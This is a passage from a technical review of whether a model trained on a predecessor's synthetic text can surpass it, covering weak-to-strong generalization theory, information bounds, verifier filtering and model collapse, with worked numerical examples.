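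The correlation does not establish that dissimilarity causes larger gains. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs on the same task, so the comparison is largely between tasks, which differ in many other ways. Goel and colleagues say that testing causation would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which is an open problem. They also left out three weaker supervisors because the gain was negative on some tasks, where the student had been more accurate than its supervisor from the start. A successor will normally start out more accurate than its predecessor too, so the omitted runs may be more relevant to the present question than the ones included.

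Perhaps the most useful part of the experiment is its breakdown of what the students learned. Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor answered correctly and whether a version of the student trained on correct labels did. Where only the correctly trained version was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. It could not have got those answers from the supervisor, so they came from its own elicited knowledge. Where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which the team attributes to complementary knowledge, meaning knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked. Where both were wrong, the student was still right on about 12% of questions, mostly by chance.

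The average accuracies also imply that on about 10% of all questions only the correctly trained version was right, and on about 3% only the supervisor was. The student therefore got around 7 points of accuracy from contradicting the supervisor with its own knowledge, and little more than 1 point from complementary knowledge. On the training questions, the balance was different, with 56% for elicited knowledge and 59% for complementary knowledge. The students apparently followed their supervisors fairly closely on the questions they trained on and relied on their own knowledge for new ones.

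These figures also give a rough estimate of how much errors overlap when student and supervisor share a human corpus. The supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of questions, and the correctly trained students got just under half of those right (10 of the 20.8 percentage points). If their errors had been fully independent of the supervisors', they would have got about 86% of those questions right, though averaging over easy and hard tasks probably accounts for some of the difference. The students therefore shared about half of their supervisors' errors, even though none had learned mainly from its supervisor's text. The remaining independence was still enough to produce a weak-to-strong gain.

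### Misfit with the weak labels

Two theories explain why a difference between the models might help, and both are about representation. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat the student's pretrained representation as fixed. Finetuning then only chooses a function to put on top of it, for instance by adjusting the last layer of a network. Write d(f, g) for the average squared difference between the outputs of two models. The main theorem is

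d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The last term, the misfit, is how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels after it trains on them. The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A developer can estimate the misfit without any correct labels.

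The theorem requires the functions available to the student to form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. This holds if finetuning adjusts only a final linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, and the trained student must be the member of the set closest to the weak labels over the whole distribution of inputs, not just over a sample. The supervisor can be any kind of model and make any kind of error.

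The proof represents each function as a point and the student's available functions as a region, which contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

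When the student chooses from all linear functions of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. The student then removes the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features cannot express and reproduces the rest. A student whose features could express everything in the weak labels would have no misfit and therefore no gain, no matter how much it knew.

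Misfit is a good sign only if the student's features can also express the truth, because a student with poor features would fit the weak labels badly too. Charikar and colleagues bound the error of students that can come close to the truth but not reach it. If the smallest error available to the student is ε, the bound increases by a term proportional to √ε, plus two terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. An ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, which could cancel the guaranteed gain in the example above, depending on the constant.

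Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the theorem to a loss based on KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, but must add an assumption about the models' confidence. They also prove that, in classification, the student's error is at least the supervisor's error minus a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. Ordinary finetuning works by reducing that disagreement, so it also reduces the student's maximum possible improvement over the supervisor.

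### Differences between features

Charikar and colleagues' theorem covers any kind of supervisor error. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, look mainly at errors that come from random noise in the labels the supervisor learned from. They assume that both models have good enough features for the task, so neither would do much better than the other with unlimited data.

In their example, the task is to identify the make of a car from a photograph. The supervisor uses the car's design, and the student uses its logo. If some photographs in the supervisor's training set have the wrong label, the supervisor learns slightly wrong associations between shapes and makes. Its mistakes then depend on the car's shape, which is mostly unrelated to the logo, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out with enough examples. A student that also relied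 on the car's design would learn the same wrong associations.

Formally, the supervisor uses d_w features and learns from n labels with noise variance σ². The student uses d_s features and learns from N weak labels. The overlap m between the two sets of features runs from 0, if they are completely unrelated, to the smaller of d_w and d_s. If the features have a Gaussian distribution, the errors due to noise are

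- supervisor: σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)
- student: σ² × [m + (d_s/N)(d_w − m)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits all of the noise in the m shared dimensions, and more weak labels do not reduce it. In the other d_w − m dimensions, the student reduces the noise to a fraction d_s/N of its original size. Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 200 supervisor features, 100 student features and overlaps of 10, 50 and 90. Taking 2,000 weak labels as an example, the formula gives the following for those values.

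| Overlap | Student's noise error relative to the supervisor's, 2,000 labels | With unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 29% | 25% |
| 90 | 48% | 45% |

Some gain remains at an overlap of 90 because the student uses fewer features than the supervisor and so has less capacity to fit noise. If both models used exactly the same features, the gain would be zero.

In the tests, a student with an overlap of 10 could outperform both its supervisor and an identical student trained on the supervisor's small set of correct labels. At an overlap of 90, it still beat its supervisor but not the student trained on correct labels. When the team reduced the label noise to a level comparable with the models' other errors, the student sometimes failed to beat even its supervisor. Dong and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues' correlation fits their theory, although the theory concerns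 overlap in features and the correlation concerns overlap in answers.

A student whose features differ from its supervisor's can still fail to beat it. A follow-up paper, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025), studies tasks such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. If unusual backgrounds are as common in the supervisor's training photographs as in the ones it labels for the student, the student always beats its supervisor given enough labels, and does so by more if their features differ. If unusual backgrounds are more common in one set than in the other, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

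If a predecessor learned a wrong boiling point in pretraining, it would repeat the error each time the question came up, so additional labels would not average it out, unlike the noise in Dong and colleagues' formula. The misfit theorem covers such errors, but the student removes them only if its features cannot express them, and a successor that had already read the wrong figure many times could presumably express it easily. Neither theory has a term for where the features came from, so independence by origin affects their predictions only by changing what the student can represent.

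## What a student can learn from text its supervisor wrote

The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data. It does not by itself settle whether a successor can know more than the predecessor that wrote its corpus, because it applies to the successor only under two strict conditions. It also limits how much information the successor has, which is different from how many questions it answers correctly.

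### The information bound

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that if a source W produces data X, and someone computes Y from X, with or without adding random noise, then I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

A successor is at the end of a longer chain. The world shapes the predecessor, the predecessor writes the text, and the successor learns from the text. Applying the inequality at each step gives

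I(world; successor) ≤ I(world; text) ≤ I(world; predecessor)

If nothing in the predecessor's weights bears on the boiling point of a compound, nothing in the successor's weights will either.

This holds only if the text depends on the world solely through the predecessor, and the successor has no other source of information about the world. The first condition fails in grounded generation, where source documents also shape the text, and when a person or program with other knowledge decides which texts to keep. The second fails if the successor's training data includes human writing or new measurements. Labels that the predecessor writes for finetuning don't violate the second condition, because they also come from the predecessor.

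Current large corpora usually meet neither condition. Trinity Large's training mix, for example, combines rephrased web pages with non-synthetic text. The bound therefore describes an extreme case, in which the predecessor writes everything from memory and nobody checks it.

### Why the bound does not limit accuracy

A successor can be more accurate than its predecessor without having more information, if it uses the information better. For example, a model that gets every yes/no question wrong has an accuracy of 0%, but reversing its answers gives the right ones. Its answers therefore have as much mutual information with the right answers as those of a model with 100% accuracy.

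Suppose a predecessor answers 100 questions, each with many possible answers. On 80 of them, it gives the right answer 75% of the time and one particular wrong answer 25% of the time. On the other 20 it has a misconception, so it gives one particular wrong answer 75% of the time and the right answer 25% of the time. If it answers each question once, it gets 80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 65 right on average.

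| What the student learns for each question | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 65 |
| The commonest of many sampled answers | 80 |
| A right answer, if a perfect checker finds one among 4 samples | about 93 |
| A right answer, if a perfect checker finds one among 16 samples | almost 100 |

A student that reads many sampled answers to each question and learns the most common one scores 80. It gains 15 points over the sampled answers without outside help, because the predecessor's occasional mistakes on the 80 questions it usually gets right no longer matter. But the student now gets the other 20 all wrong, because the right answer to each is in the minority. More samples would only make it clearer that the wrong answer is more common.

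A perfect checker discards all the wrong answers and nothing else. Four samples include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%, on each of the 80 questions and 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68.4%, on each of the 20. The checker therefore leaves right answers for about 79.7 + 13.7 = 93.4 questions.

The difference between 80 and 93 has to come from outside the predecessor. Its answers split 75% to 25% on every question, so they don't show which questions involve misconceptions. If every set of 20 questions out of the 100 were equally likely to be the ones with misconceptions, identifying the right set would take about 69 bits of information. The checker's verdicts provide that information.

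The 15 points from learning the most common answer are also less useful than they look, because the predecessor could have scored 80 itself by giving its most common answer to each question. If it labels the successor's finetuning data with those answers, a successor that scores 80 has a weak-to-strong gain of zero.

### Averaging out errors and combining facts

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. In its theory, several experts answer the same questions, and a model learns to imitate the mixture. If the model samples answers in the proportions it learned, it cannot beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of theirs. It can beat the best expert at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote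 among the experts.

They also prove that a model trained on a single expert's answers will outperform that expert at a low enough temperature, if the expert gives the best answer most of the time and otherwise picks at random. This is the closest case to a successor with a single predecessor. The result depends on the mistakes being random, so the successor would still learn the predecessor's 20 misconceptions.

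In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on chess games from Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, which leaves less for a vote to correct. The researchers caution that their results show models removing errors, not finding solutions that no human expert could.

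A corpus written by thousands of people gives a model thousands of partly independent judgments to average. A predecessor trained on that corpus has already done much of this averaging, and its text reflects the result. All its documents come from one model with one set of misconceptions, however many it writes.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They finetuned small language models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, whose facts the models could not already know. When each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. It outperformed the experts through the same averaging that Zhang and colleagues describe.

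The next mechanism, skill selection, can work even when most experts share a misconception, but only if experts write more often about subjects they know. Suppose chemists give the right boiling point 90% of the time and novelists 20%, and the novelists who are wrong all give the same figure. If chemists write 8 of every 10 passages on the subject, 76% of the passages have the right figure. If they write only 2 of every 10, 34% do, and a model will learn the novelists' mistake. Abreu and colleagues' model reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

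A single predecessor might provide something similar. If it is more reliable when it writes like a chemistry handbook than like a novel, and it mostly mentions boiling points in the handbook style, the correct figure could be the most common one in the corpus. Abreu and colleagues did not test this with one author.

The last mechanism, skill generalization, combines facts from different experts. One expert might know which town a woman was born in, and another might know who the town's mayor is. The model has to name the mayor of her birthplace, which neither expert could do. A one-billion-parameter Llama model learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

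A successor could also learn by combining facts from different documents, because its predecessor may have written two facts separately and never connected them. But the predecessor has both facts, so it could also work out the answer given enough time. The successor has an advantage only if it is better at combining facts than its predecessor.

### New conclusions from more computation

The data-processing inequality does not account for the computation needed to extract information. Under it, a mathematician who proves a theorem of arithmetic adds no information, because the axioms already imply the theorem. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to measure what a model with limited computing power can learn from data.

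They propose a measure called epiplexity. Take some data X and consider every program P that can predict the data within a time limit T. The best program minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, which represents the structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data. The other term, time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that observer. Repetitive text has little of either. A file of random digits has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn.

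Computation can increase epiplexity, but it doesn't always. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells where a simple rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps, using three rules of about the same length. Rule 15 produced a simple pattern that the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produced what looked like noise, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture of noise and regular structures, and the models kept improving as they trained for longer.

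A model can also learn skills that were not used to produce its training data. An author may choose the murderer before writing a detective novel, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this with sequences of symbols generated from a table of probabilities, and hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence, which the program that generated the data did not need to do.

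A successor could benefit from its predecessor's text in two ways. It could read, as ordinary text, a proof that the predecessor spent a long time working through. It could also learn to make inferences from the text that the predecessor never had to make. Both seem most promising in mathematics and programming, where the answers follow from premises the predecessor already has.

Computation helps much less with facts that someone had to observe. In principle, a large enough simulation of the laws of physics could produce a compound's boiling point, but a language model that has memorized the wrong figure usually can't run one. More reasoning may show that the figure conflicts with something else the model has learned, without revealing the right value. Epiplexity doesn't capture this difference, because it measures how much structure a model can learn, whether or not that structure is true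 or useful for a particular task, so an elaborate but false theory could have high epiplexity.

### Training a model on its own text

If a model can improve from its own unaided writing, some of its abilities must have been present but hard to reach. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by having pretrained models write text from only the token that marks the start of a document. They then finetuned models on about 5 million tokens of this text, without filtering it for quality.

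Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, mathematics and code after training on its own text. The same amount of ordinary text from a public corpus did not produce these gains, so further training alone does not explain them. On a set of school mathematics problems, the largest gain appeared early and then faded. LLaMA-3.2-1B improved only on multiple-choice comprehension tests and got worse at code. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training amplifies what the model already learned in pretraining. The results would be hard to explain otherwise, since the text contains no information that the model lacked. The 6.6 points that Qwen3-0.6B gained from its own labels may have a similar explanation.

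Qwen2.5-0.5B was also trained on text from other models. Its own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series. Qwen3-8B is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, but its developers trained it differently, and its text helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B was the least useful and often made the student worse. Neither the text's similarity to the test questions nor its average probability under the student explained this ranking.

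The case for independence is that a student can best correct its supervisor by using knowledge the supervisor lacks, but in this experiment the student learned most from models like itself. Both can be true if text from similar models is good at bringing out abilities the student already has and bad at supplying new ones. If so, training a successor on text its predecessor wrote could be efficient but leave the predecessor's misconceptions in place.

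The experiment provides little evidence about the size of either effect in pretraining, because every student had already learned from a huge human-written corpus and the finetuning used a very low learning rate. A successor that starts from random weights has no abilities to amplify until it has learned some from the predecessor's text.

### Generators trained on the same data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, argue that synthetic text can help a student even when the model that writes it learned from the same data. Their main experiments do not test this, because the synthetic text came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an outside model much more capable than the students. The students had 300 million parameters and were pretrained on 200 million tokens of web text, together with up to 32 synthetic texts for each web page.

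With rephrased pages, the students predicted new web text as well as they would have with 1.48 times as much real data. Joining all versions of a page into one long "megadoc" raised this to 1.64, and inserting explanations between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80. Some of the benefit could come from Llama's much broader training, so these figures alone do not show that a generator with no additional data would help.

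Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that generated text would help even if the generator were not far ahead of the student. When they increased the student to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the same generator, the benefit grew. If the text helped only because the generator was far ahead, a more capable student should have benefited less. They also note that making the generator stronger stops helping beyond a certain point. But a generator that is too weak can do harm, which is why they did not use one trained on their own 200 million tokens.

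Their most direct evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was both the writer and the student. Further training on a small collection of articles improved its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training on its own rephrased versions improved it by 16.6%. The rephrased versions added no facts about the articles, so this is a good example of a model using the same information better. But the model had each article in its context as it wrote, so the experiment supports grounded generation and doesn't show that a model can teach its successor more by writing from memory.

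Another result in the megadocs study is closer to that case. Kim and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which a model with the same architecture and training data as the student writes text without a source document. This can improve a single student. They then averaged the predictions of several students and estimated the loss that an unlimited number would reach. It was 3.32 with self-distillation and 3.31 without it, where lower is better. Self-distillation therefore seems to provide a benefit that averaging also provides. Rephrased web pages lowered this estimated loss by at least 0.12, so their benefit must be of a different kind, though the outside generator may again account for some of it.

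The students also trained on the original web pages throughout. In a test with two rephrased versions of each page, Kim and colleagues attribute 70% of the improvement from joining the versions to mixing in the real data. Their results are therefore encouraging for developers who want to get more from a fixed set of human documents, but weak evidence about replacing them.

### What a checker can add

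A checker that selects among the predecessor's answers can add information without writing any text itself. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that accurate on 60.4% of problems, but the one it rated most probable was that accurate on only 19.2%. A checker may therefore have many accurate answers to select from that the model can't pick out itself.

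The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share p of the predecessor's answers are wrong, and the checker keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Right answers will outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as saying that p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, the student's accuracy is 100% if p is below p* and 0% if p is above it. Without a checker, φ and ψ are equal and p* is one half.

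Their student learns a general rule, so right answers to some questions can correct wrong answers to others. This helps less with isolated facts, where the inequality has to hold for each fact separately. On the 20 questions with misconceptions, p is 0.75, so the checker must keep wrong answers less than a third as often as right ones. If it keeps every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, 100 samples leave 25 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the student learns the right answer. If it keeps 40% of the wrong ones, 30 of them remain and the student learns the misconception.

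The eigenvalue experiment followed the same pattern. Feng and colleagues trained new models on up to 10 million of the first model's answers, 50 times as many examples as that model had learned from. Without a checker, the new models were less accurate than the first model, but a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. The new models started to beat the first one at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps all the right answers and a little over half of the wrong ones.

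A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues finetuned Llama-2 to summarize news articles and then selected some of its summaries to train on. A finetuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's own selections worked better and produced a model that outperformed the original. They attribute the improvement partly to the new articles that came with the summaries, which gave the model new information. They measured quality crudely, by counting words shared with a human-written summary, so the comparison between the two checkers may not hold for other tasks.

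When a verifier filters a student's training data, the student eventually learns the verifier's errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies a model that repeatedly retrains on its own outputs after a verifier has filtered them. The model improves at first because the filter removes random variation. In the long run it converges to the verifier's knowledge, so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. The proof covers simple statistical models, and the paper leaves the dynamics in language models to future work.

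In the 100-question example, a checker with the same 20 misconceptions as the predecessor would keep the wrong answers to those questions and discard the right ones. The student would still score 80, but the right answers, previously a quarter of the samples on those questions, would be gone from the text, and a better checker could no longer recover them. If the predecessor checks its own text, including by keeping only the samples to which it assigns the highest probability, the chain is closed again and the information bound applies in full.

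### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a reward that depends on the result. AlphaZero is the best-known example of learning this way without human data. It learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human. Finzi and colleagues use it to show how much a system can gain from computation alone. The rules of chess determine who wins each game, so AlphaZero received no information about chess beyond what its own program already contained. It needed an enormous amount of computation to turn the rules into good play.

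Chemistry is different because no short, practical program determines the outcome of an experiment. If a model proposes a boiling point and a laboratory measures it, the measurement is new information. So is the result of running the model's program on a real machine, or a customer's decision to accept or reject its advice. Text that records or has passed such tests carries information about the world that did not come through the predecessor. A successor that learns from this text can gain independent knowledge even if the predecessor wrote every word.

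Each reward provides little information. A pass or a fail provides at most one bit, whereas a sentence that states the right boiling point provides several. Feedback also works best for answers the model already gives some of the time. A model with a 25% chance of giving the right answer needs four attempts on average to find it, while a model with a one-in-a-million chance needs a million. Being told that an answer is wrong doesn't help much if there are many other possible answers.

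An improvement after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward supplied the knowledge. Alemohammad and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that random or incorrect rewards produced large gains in mathematics for a Qwen model but not for LLaMA or OLMo models. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have had the ability. To show that feedback gave a successor knowledge its predecessor lacked, a developer would have to compare real rewards with random ones, or test the successor on questions its predecessor consistently gets wrong.

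Outcomes and checkers are also least available where weak-to-strong generalization matters most. When developers can run a program or check a proof, they could use the result as a label instead of asking the predecessor. Researchers began studying weak supervision because of work that people cannot reliably evaluate. A successor's independent knowledge of code might help it with such work, but only to the extent that what it learned from testable problems carries over to untestable ones.

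## How knowledge is lost when models are trained on earlier models' text

A successor trained only on text its predecessor generated without outside sources cannot have more information about the world than the predecessor. It will normally have less, because the text won't include everything the predecessor learned. When each model in a series is trained on the previous one's text, accuracy and variety decline, and rare content disappears first. Researchers call this model collapse, though they disagree about what the term covers.

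### Why rare facts disappear first

Suppose one document in a million states the boiling point of an obscure compound, and a model has learned to write documents in exactly those proportions. If it writes a million documents, one of them will state the boiling point on average, but the actual number varies. The probability that none does is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on documents that omit a fact can't pass that fact on. A fact with frequency π is missing from all n documents with probability (1 − π)^n.

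A fact that survives one copy may still become rarer. If a model mentions a fact five times per million documents on average, the million documents it writes might contain only two mentions, and the next model would learn that two per million is the normal frequency. The table gives the probability that a fact has disappeared if every model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes a million documents for the next one.

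| Original mentions per million documents | Gone after 1 copy | Gone after 3 copies | Gone after 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3% |

Training one successor on its predecessor's text therefore risks losing only the rarest facts, and a longer corpus makes even those less likely to be lost. If the predecessor writes ten million documents instead of one million, the chance of losing a fact that appears in one document per million on average falls from 37% to about 0.005%. A longer corpus can't restore facts that the predecessor never learned.

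### Replacing old data and keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute both kinds of collapse to errors from sampling, from models that cannot represent the data exactly, and from imperfect training methods. Only the sampling error disappears with unlimited data.

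Their language experiment finetuned the open 125-million-parameter model OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation of every 64-token block in that text, then trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When later generations saw none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

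Two features of the design affect these results in opposite directions. The models generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so discards unusual content faster than random sampling would. But every prompt was human text, and each new generation of the model started from one already trained on human text, which would slow the loss.

Critics have mostly objected to a different assumption, that each generation's text replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chains of language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. The first model in each chain was pretrained on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on held-out stories rose from generation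 to generation. When each model trained on the original stories and all the generated ones, error stayed level or fell. Keeping the old stories also gave later models more training data, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. Models trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

The team's analysis of linear regression shows why keeping the earlier data helps. If the first model's error is 1 and each model's output replaces the previous data, every copy adds another 1, so the error is 2 after one copy and 11 after ten. If all the data accumulate instead, the i-th model adds only 1/i², because the newest data are a small part of the total. The error is then 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 after one copy and never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, or about 1.64.

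The language experiment is weaker evidence about rare knowledge because TinyStories contains few obscure facts, and because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it, so even the "real" data were synthetic. An experiment with photographs of faces is more informative: with accumulated data, the image models still produced major variations such as gender but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Keeping old data may therefore protect average quality better than it protects rare content.

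Accumulating data across generations protects models only under certain conditions. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let data accumulate but trained each generation on a fixed-size subset, and found that the models slowly degraded. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

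Gerstgrasser and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that generated text is added to existing data than that it replaces it, because earlier web text remains available after a model is trained. This is a good objection if the concern is the gradual spread of generated text online. It is less relevant to a corpus written by the predecessor, because the developer decides how much human text to keep. A developer who discards all of it and has the predecessor write from memory replaces the data completely, though only once.

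### How much harm a small synthetic share does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues were more pessimistic about mixing real and synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In their mathematical model, even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets eventually stop improving the result.

The reason is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose the real documents give a compound's boiling point correctly, the synthetic ones give a figure 10 degrees too high, and the model can only learn the average. If 1% of the documents are synthetic, the model's answer will be 0.1 degrees too high, however many documents it reads. Dohmatob and colleagues show that, in linear regression with plenty of data, the extra squared error is approximately

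p² × (squared difference between the synthetic and real rules)

where p is the synthetic share. At a share of 1%, the extra error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with purely synthetic data. At 10% it is one hundredth, and at 50% a quarter. So the result is less alarming than it sounds, because the limit on improvement exists at 1% but is very low.

This theory applies even to a single round of training on any consistently wrong source, so it fits a predecessor with misconceptions better than the theories of sampling loss do. But a language model can learn that chemistry handbooks give one figure and blog posts another, instead of averaging them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale pretraining on synthetic data did not necessarily make models worse. Rephrased text often sped up learning, while textbook-style text written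 from scratch often did harm.

### What counts as collapse

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions of collapse. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data, which can be any rise, a catastrophic rise, or a rise without limit. The other five define it as vanishing variety, a change in how performance scales with data, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the loss of rare content, or the appearance of content unlike anything in the real data.

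Researchers can look at the same result and disagree about whether a model collapsed. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later cited it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had not grown without limit.

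Schaeffer and colleagues predict that accumulated synthetic data will not cause a catastrophic rise in average error. They also calculate how long total collapse, where a model can produce only one output, would take in one of Shumailov and colleagues' simple models. The time is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy (a measure of variety), which for real text would mean trillions of successive models. Rare facts can disappear much sooner, since the same kind of sampling can remove 37% of one-in-a-million facts in a single copy. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare content, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

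For a successor that has to correct its predecessor, the loss of rare content is the definition that matters most.

### Fresh data, copying and change

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) contains the most detailed current measurements of that loss. Le borrows from research on cultural evolution, which studies how human populations keep or lose skills when people learn by copying each other. In Le's experiments, each model in a chain trains on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model.

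Le's theory follows the share of facts that the chain holds at generation t, written q_t:

q_(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q_t

- φ is the probability that the fresh text supplies a fact.
- σ is the copying fidelity, the probability that a fact the previous model held survives in the text it writes.
- u is the probability that the fact changes between generations, which would make the copy out of date.

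The next generation holds a fact if the fresh text supplies it, or if the previous model held it, copied it successfully and it is still true. Over many generations, the share settles at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

If fresh text supplies 40% of the facts, copying preserves 80% and no facts change, q* is 0.4 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.77. If 10% of the facts change each generation, q* falls to about 0.70, and the chain holds outdated versions of about another 6.5%, according to a companion equation. Without fresh text, φ is zero and the chain eventually loses everything unless copying is perfect and no facts change.

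The value of φ is usually higher than the fresh share of the corpus. If a full human corpus would contain five mentions of a fact on average, a corpus with 30% fresh text would contain 1.5 fresh mentions on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 78%.

Le first tested sampling loss with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. They are far simpler than modern language models, but researchers can count exactly what they retain. Each chain ran for 12 generations, with a 30,000-token corpus at each one. Rare words were those outside the 1,000 most frequent, and coverage compares their share of each generation's corpus with their share of the original. These are the results for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

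| Training text | Coverage from fresh text alone | Coverage after 12 generations | Perplexity relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fresh text | none | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| All earlier text kept | not measured | 1.00 | 1.3 |

For *Moby-Dick*, coverage after 12 generations was within 0.02 of these figures, and coverage from fresh text alone was 0.02 to 0.04 lower. With 10% fresh text, the corpus held about three times as many rare words as the fresh text alone, because each generation received a new random selection and the copies preserved part of earlier selections. Keeping all earlier text gives perfect coverage because the original corpus is still there, but perplexity still rose, so a corpus can contain a fact without the model learning it well.

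Le also calculated how many rare words random sampling alone would remove, without fitting anything to the results. The prediction was never off by more than 0.03. For these simple models, sampling explains nearly all of the loss of rare words.

### Losing facts and repeating old ones

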